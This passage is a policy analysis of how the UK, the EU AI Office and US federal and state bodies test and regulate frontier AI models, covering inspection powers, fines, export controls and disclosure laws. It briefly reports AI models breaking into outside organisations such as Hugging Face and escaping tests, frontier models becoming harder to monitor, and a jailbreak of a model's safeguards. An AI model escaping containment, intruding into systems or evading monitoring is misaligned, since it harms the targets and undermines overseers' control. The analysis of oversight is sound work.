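### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

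The government had already moved towards one part of such a framework. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, health care and drinking water, was in the House of Lords when the access dispute ended. Its original scope was narrow. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister explained that "the scope of the Bill is tight" because the government had chosen services whose failure would threaten lives.

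On 12 October Narayan announced that ministers were considering how to strengthen the regime against AI-enabled cyber-attacks and AI systems that escape human control. He mentioned near-miss reporting and AI incident investigations. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again.

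Smith (2026) gives a more dramatic account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd. On Smith's reading, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. It would also let politicians impose sanctions on a company that refused. Both descriptions could be true, because a government can take a broad power for a modest purpose. But a later government could use the same power for something else, so the wording of the clause matters more than its sponsors' stated purpose.

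The power would apply to developers through their customers. The Bill would let regulators of essential services designate a company as a "critical supplier" if its failure could disrupt those services, and place security duties on it. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre relied on an AI model, the law could cover both the model and its developer. This could include the developer of an open-weight model that another firm had adapted.

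On this account, ministers rather than UK AISI would hold the new power. The institute has the testers, so a minister who wanted to inspect a model would probably turn to it. Its staff would then sometimes test at a company's invitation and sometimes on behalf of a government that could impose penalties. The clause applies to AI companies, so it would not regulate the institute's own tests.

The clause may also do less for pre-release access than its timing suggests. An essential service can depend only on a model it already uses, and a new model has no users before launch. Ministers might argue that a developer designated because of its current model must also submit the next one. If that argument failed, the clause would give the UK a right to inspect models only after release, and pre-release access would remain much as it was in September 2026.

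Smith accepts that AI carries real risks and that governments should reduce them. One of Smith's objections is that the government introduced the clause at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial amendments. Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. This is a fair complaint, particularly as the government had promised on 12 October to work through the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. Ministers can reply that the government will still consult industry on the secondary legislation (detailed rules made under an Act). However, Parliament usually gives secondary legislation much less scrutiny than a bill, and cannot normally amend it.

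Another objection is that Britain depends on foreign models, so it should avoid annoying the companies that make them. Smith cites the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers released 7% of models later in the UK than in the United States, or not at all. The figure for the EU was 11%. Delays also weaken security, because defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do. The British government has used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments.

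These figures are weaker evidence against the clause than they look. The UK had no frontier AI law when developers held back that 7%, so the cause must be something else, such as other regulations or the companies' commercial priorities. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a better guide to what stricter AI rules might add, though it could also have other causes. Still, a developer that regards the British market as small might well delay a launch there to avoid an inspection.

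The clause had not changed the UK's basic position by 18 November, when the committee published its list of gaps. After the Bill becomes an Act, the government still plans to consult industry and make secondary legislation to complete the new regime. Until then, UK AISI must keep asking developers for their models.

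## Statutory enforcement: the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has the legal backing that UK AISI lacks. If a developer refuses to give the Office information or access to a model, the European Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's enforcement powers over AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, and by early December it had publicly used only the mildest of them, the power to require companies to answer questions.

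### Which models and what duties

The AI Act's model rules cover every general-purpose model that a developer places on the EU market. The European Commission explains that the rules apply wherever the developer is located, so American and Chinese companies have the same duties as European ones.

Developers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act treats the most powerful models as posing "systemic risk", for example to democratic processes or public security. Their developers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, the documentation duties do not apply to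 free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore find out about a frontier model while the developer is still training it. No British law guarantees UK AISI the same notice. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as their abilities and number of users.

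Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers of models on the market before that date generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### Who takes the decisions

The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, not a separate agency. activeMind.legal's *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on AI models and requires it to entrust the work to the office. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, an annotated copy of the law, includes a definition under which every mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. In practice, the office investigates and negotiates, while the Commission issues the formal demands, orders and fines.

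National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules, which cover AI systems (the finished products that people use). *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, found that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries in March 2026, seven months after all 27 member states should have designated theirs. The rules for AI models avoid this kind of delay because the AI Office enforces them centrally.

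It also means that a political body makes the decisions. The Commission negotiates trade agreements for the EU, so the institution that would fine OpenAI also has to deal with Washington. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price" after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law.

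### From questions to withdrawal

Enforcement usually starts with an information request. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that the law requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they supply.

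An evaluation goes further than an information request because the office can test the model itself. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows this if answers to information requests are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Commission can then demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to run the tests.

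The article covers access through an API (the interface other software uses to reach a model) and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention access to a version with the safeguards off, which UK AISI needed for its Zero Energy test. The wording is probably broad enough to include such access, but a developer could dispute that, and the Commission has no precedent to cite.

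Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also make a developer meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally "requests", but they work as orders because the Commission can fine a company that ignores them.

The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. It cannot base such an order on documents alone, so this power depends on the quality of the office's testing. The text sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. It requires only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would presumably expect strong evidence before letting the Commission remove a product from the whole EU market.

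Before the Commission demands any measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model then commits to reducing the risk, the Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter without issuing an order. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

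A commitment from the developer could be the quickest way to get a dangerous model fixed, because a developer that has agreed to a remedy has little reason to fight it in court. However, the Act's list of grounds for fining model developers does not specifically mention breaking a commitment. The Commission could argue that doing so infringes the Act or amounts to ignoring a measure, but it would have to win that argument to impose a fine.

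### The maximum fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the model rules, fails to answer an information request properly, denies access for an evaluation, or ignores an order. The same ceiling applies in all four cases. If $T$ is the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, in millions of euros, the maximum fine in millions of euros is

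$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03\,T,\ 15)$$

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. The fixed amount of €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it would be 15% of annual turnover.

Christoph gives a lower ceiling for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Article 101 contains no such tier, and the figures may come from the Act's separate penalties for AI systems. A lower ceiling would also have been a bad design, because the developer in the example would have risked at most €200 million by hiding evidence of a serious breach and up to €600 million by handing it over. With a single ceiling, a company gains nothing from hiding evidence unless it expects the Commission never to find out.

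The actual fine may be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company has made. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A fine of 3% of turnover is large, but the EU's data protection law allows up to 4%, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows up to 6%. A leading model may also earn its developer more than 3% of turnover. It could then be cheaper for the company to pay the fine once than to withdraw the model, unless the Commission fined it again for continuing to refuse.

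### The Code of Practice and the dialogues

The Act describes a developer's safety duties in general terms. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a more detailed way to show that they comply. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

Signing the Code changes how the office treats a company, though it does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that they will enjoy "increased trust". Companies that do not sign can expect more information requests and must supply more detail, according to Christoph. Signing may also reduce a fine, because the Commission must take commitments in a code into account.

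This arrangement saves work for a small office and gives developers a reason to sign. However, it rewards companies for a promise before anyone has checked whether they keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose conduct the Commission is now examining, both signed.

The office also prefers talking with developers to using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice". The office began these talks in the year before its powers took effect, to discuss how developers assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", when the powers take effect. The talks need no formal request, and the office may use its legal powers if the talks are not sufficient.

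The dialogues resemble UK AISI's conversations with developers, except that both sides know the Commission can now compel an answer. They belong at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, where regulators rely on persuasion. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether that persuasion works, because the Commission's account gives no example of a safety practice that a dialogue has changed.

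### Testers, lawyers and outside experts

Separate teams in the AI Office do the technical and legal work. According to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, the AI Safety Unit identifies systemic risks, possible ways to reduce them, and ways to test for them. The Regulation and Compliance Unit handles investigations and sanctions. A serious case needs both units, because the lawyers cannot order a developer to reduce a risk until somebody has evaluated the model.

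The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects, can send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model if a simple majority of its members agree. The office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. The alert does not oblige it to act, but it would be awkward for the Commission to ignore a formal warning from experts it had chosen. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information on its behalf. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

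National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, as can companies that build products on it. These companies may notice a fault before the Commission does. The Commission opened a complaints channel for them two days before the powers took effect (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

### Staff

At the end of July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, said the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical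 backgrounds.

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Christoph. The two core teams have 72 people in total. If every proposed new post went to those teams, they would have 110, still 50 short, and some of these people also have other work. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its estimate may be high. Even so, the office's safety team is less than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff, and it has to produce evidence that courts will accept.

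The AI Office has had difficulty recruiting staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) reported that at least two people had left the office for UK AISI that year. It also put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of UK AISI's initial funding.

### What the Digital Omnibus added

The office's workload grew just before its powers took effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It makes the office the only supervisor of two large groups of AI systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The second is AI systems in the very large online platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers. Exceptions include certain systems for law enforcement,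 financial institutions and courts.

These duties extend well beyond frontier risk. For example, since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the office must enforce this ban for the systems it supervises. If a national authority suspects that one of those systems does not comply with the law, the office has four months to say whether it will act. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so some of the office's work will start later.

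In return, the office gained stronger powers over AI systems than it has over models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also order a company to preserve data and impose penalties that grow each day until the company obeys. The amendments explicitly allow it to fine a company for breaking a binding commitment. The articles on models provide for none of this. For example, the office could inspect a developer's EU premises when investigating its chatbot, but it must rely on written answers and access to the model when investigating the underlying model.

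The amended Act promises the office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so EU budget negotiators still decide how many staff it gets. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the office planned to hire 53 people for the additional work. That is more than the 38 posts the Commission later proposed, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

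### The first four months

The Commission first used its powers in the last full week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had left some out because it was already in close dialogue with them. The Commission separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and after that the company risks a fine.

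The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. During tests in the summer, the companies' models had broken into outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Both companies had volunteered documents about these incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

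In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported, citing a spokesperson, that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

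On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has announced no evaluation, order or fine under the model rules.

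An investigation would face the basic legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, a question Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, and its model rules apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, so a company could argue that an internal test falls outside the rules. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

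The Commission's position seems reasonable for a model that the company was selling, or about to sell, in the EU, since the duty to assess risks would mean little if it did not cover what happened in the company's own tests. The position is weaker for a model that the company never intended to release. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the EU will have much the same pre-release gap that British MPs found in the UK.

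### Is the office too cautious?

Critics complained before the powers took effect. In July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face intrusion as "silence". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Touzet wanted the office to focus its small staff on the few developers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident.

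In November, Pour Demain and other organisations wrote to EU leaders, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they called for the information requests to be followed by the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

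The Commission is starting with dialogue mainly because most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and are already implementing it. Talks can clear up misunderstandings about new rules and need fewer staff than a legal case. The Act also slows enforcement, because the Commission must usually collect information before it can evaluate a model for compliance, and must evaluate the model before it can order the developer to reduce a risk. A hasty order that the Court of Justice later overturned would damage the office more than a few months' delay. Some developers might also respond to harsh enforcement by delaying the release of their models in Europe.

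The AI Office's pace so far does not look unusually slow. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the proceedings changed the platforms' behaviour anyway. A formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would put the AI Office on a similar schedule.

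The critics have a stronger argument about verification. The summer's incidents happened after the office had spent a year in dialogue with developers. They show that the office needs a way to check what developers tell it, though they don't prove that the talks failed, since nobody knows whether earlier fines would have prevented the incidents. An evaluation would provide that check without a large fine. The office may carry one out to check compliance if a developer's answers to formal requests are insufficient, and the Commission is now deciding whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers are sufficient.

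An evaluation would show what the models can do and how well their safeguards work, but it would show much less about why the companies failed to contain their own tests. To find that out, investigators would probably have to question staff and examine internal records. For models, the Act lets the Commission request such evidence but not enter the companies' premises to collect it.

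## Testing and coercion in separate agencies: the United States

Unlike the European Union, the United States has no detailed law for restricting AI models, and its testing body, CAISI, cannot compel a developer to do anything. The European Commission has not yet used its law to restrict a model, but on 12 June 2026 a letter from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models for every customer in the world. CAISI is part of that department, but the letter came from the department's export-control side and was based on a law about foreign trade.

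### A tester inside a standards agency

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, does not license products or fine companies, and the AI standards it helps to write are voluntary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where the regulator NHTSA runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI can run tests but cannot set binding standards for developers.

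In autumn 2026 CAISI got its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. A State Department cable extended the term to the department's emails, speeches and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The centre's official tasks have hardly changed, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. Many of its documents carry the older name, CAISI.

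CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. On paper, this access is as good as UK AISI's.

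The public learns much less from it. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and that Congress began asking why in August. The centre still publishes guidance. NIST's recent news includes a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on how to measure "uplift", the extra help that an AI system gives its user with a task.

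Its leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Department of Commerce. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

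Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. UK AISI is also close to its head of government, as its directors write to the British prime minister directly. But it publishes many of its results, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if political pressure softens them. The American centre has moved closer to the White House and become more secretive in the same year, which makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss.

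Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of top technical experts the centre could hire.

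Of these sums, only $100 million would give the centre more money than UK AISI. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress decides separately each year how much to provide. The full House and the Senate must still pass the bill. In November the centre was receiving $10 million a year and did not have the name the bill would give it. The bill would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but Roll Call's account mentions no new power over developers.

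### Who runs the classified test

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the most important testing decisions to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The order gave the treasury, defence and homeland security departments 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The defence department acts through the NSA, and homeland security through its cyber security agency, CISA. The three departments must consult NIST, among other bodies, but the order does not mention CAISI.

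The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording could refer to the choice of threshold, the judgement that a particular model has crossed it, or both.

The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners may include firms that run critical infrastructure. This is meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same model.

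The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, so the government may have the model for more than 30 days before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House postponed the signing in May over concerns about American competitiveness and then shortened the period, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss risks if it is too short, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if major developers decline to take part.

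The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI does look for biological and chemical dangers, but under its own agreements with developers.

### What "voluntary" means

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can therefore stay out of the framework without breaking the order. But the section does not forbid licensing under other laws, and a later section preserves the authority that agencies already have. The Department of Commerce used its export-control authority against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

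The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the significant procedures it creates, including a government-managed pre-release review. In practice, developers may have even less choice. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that the government must now approve the companies that get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The developers previously chose these companies themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

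The US government can put pressure on developers without a legal order because they depend on it for contracts, export permissions and goodwill. In September 2026, a White House request was apparently enough to make two of them withhold models from British testers. Araujo and colleagues thought that fear of enforcement helped the first safety institutes get access. American developers have now seen what enforcement can look like, so their consent is probably less voluntary than it was in 2024.

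Outsiders cannot judge the framework. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but did not release the document, the test metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and does not appear to have done so since. The test questions should stay secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and criminals could learn from them, but these reasons do not apply to the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts or how a developer can dispute a result.

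The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This objection reads "such a determination" as covering both the threshold and the individual models. If the test is badly designed, the director who approved it is the person best placed to notice, and there is no outside expert to catch the error. The federation also complains that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although the status brings early access to the most advanced models.

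Its remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of the nonprofit MITRE, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who understand both AI and cyber security, and they do not depend on developers for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Third-party assessment would add some time and cost to a review that may last only 30 days.

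The research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The federation wants the defence department, which includes the NSA, to designate them, and many already work for the department. An assessor with a reputation to protect could still spot technical mistakes that the NSA had missed. The proposal would offer less protection against political pressure, because the assessor and the NSA would both answer to the defence secretary.

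### How an export licence can stop a release

Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of the Department of Commerce, administers them for products with both civilian and military uses. The rules also cover "deemed exports", so a company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, even its own employee.

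The department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular activity now requires a licence. It does not always need to write a public rule first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters, which it does not publish, to restrict semiconductor sales to China.

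The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter to Anthropic on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use the company's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered the company's own foreign staff. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the American customers whom the letter did not restrict.

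Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic believed the immediate cause was a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The two explanations are compatible, since a spy could use a jailbreak to gain access to abilities that the safeguards normally block. Anthropic argued that the technique it had seen revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the department published no evidence that would let anyone check.

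The legal basis was also unclear at first. Before the letter became public, Just Security wrote that the most likely basis was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* later identified a different provision of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

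The controls lasted 18 days. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 26 June the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies that used Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter Lutnick wrote four days later, which said a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

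### What the Anthropic case reveals about the power

The great advantage of this power is speed. The European Commission must evaluate a model before it can order the developer to reduce a systemic risk, whereas the US government got two models taken offline on the day it asked. If Fable 5 had really been helping foreign spies break into American networks, even a week of procedure could have allowed serious harm.

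The export-control power is a poor substitute for a safety power, because it controls who may use a model and not how safe the model is. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans and let its American staff use a dangerous model internally. A model that might escape its operators' control would be no safer if only Americans used it, yet an export licence would cover only foreign users. The power also does not restrict models that Chinese companies develop and release themselves.

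Testing was also only weakly connected to coercion. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack the model's safeguards. No tester found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic warned at the launch that narrower ones probably existed. After the launch, the government acted on a reported jailbreak, and it is unclear whether CAISI helped to assess it. Kessler's answer concerned other agencies, so Lutnick may have consulted the testers in his own department, but no AI law required him to.

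The formula $P = s \times t \times a$ treats action as the last step, taken after a test has found a danger. In this case the government could act very effectively, but outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on a sound finding. A high $a$ can therefore do harm as well as good, because mistaken orders take effect as quickly as correct ones.

In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government "block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in November. But the company argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to everyone. This is plausible, since no developer currently seems able to prevent every jailbreak. It also explains why a one-off order worries developers, who cannot predict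 which flaw will provoke the next one.

Some observers suspected that the administration had singled Anthropic out. The defence department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security could not see why the department had restricted only Anthropic's models. The suspicion may be unfair, but the government has no good way to refute it because it sent a secret letter to only one company. Just Security thought the department might have no alternative to such private directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules for AI.

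### The states' disclosure laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that depend on disclosure instead of approval. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach behind California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which inspired the other two laws. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims.

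SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the office summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. These summaries partly address the problem British MPs identified, that a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it, but the developer writes the assessment and the state does not test the model.

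California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. A Californian penalty would therefore hurt a large developer mainly through bad publicity, unless the attorney general could prove many violations.

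New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline and higher penalties. Large developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the developers. A financial regulator has more experience supervising large companies than an emergency-management agency does, but neither has had much reason to employ people who can test a frontier model.

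Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, and the disclosure duties begin in January 2027. Mills reports that the law also requires third-party audits, which would let outsiders check a company's claims. But auditors who depend on developers for fees may hesitate to criticise them, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, compares the three laws and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi agrees that the Californian law is a first step and wants the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. State officials receive incident reports but have no counterpart to CAISI's testers, while CAISI has no legal right to demand those reports.

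### Proposals in Congress

The state laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override many state AI laws for three years. It would also establish CAISI in statute and add federal rules on transparency and audits for frontier models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the House Democrats' commission on AI did not support the draft.

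Other bills would make testing compulsory. Under a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their most advanced models, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the senators' view that legislators should consider extreme scenarios. Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluations before deployment mainly to prevent discrimination. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider whether voluntary testing is still enough.

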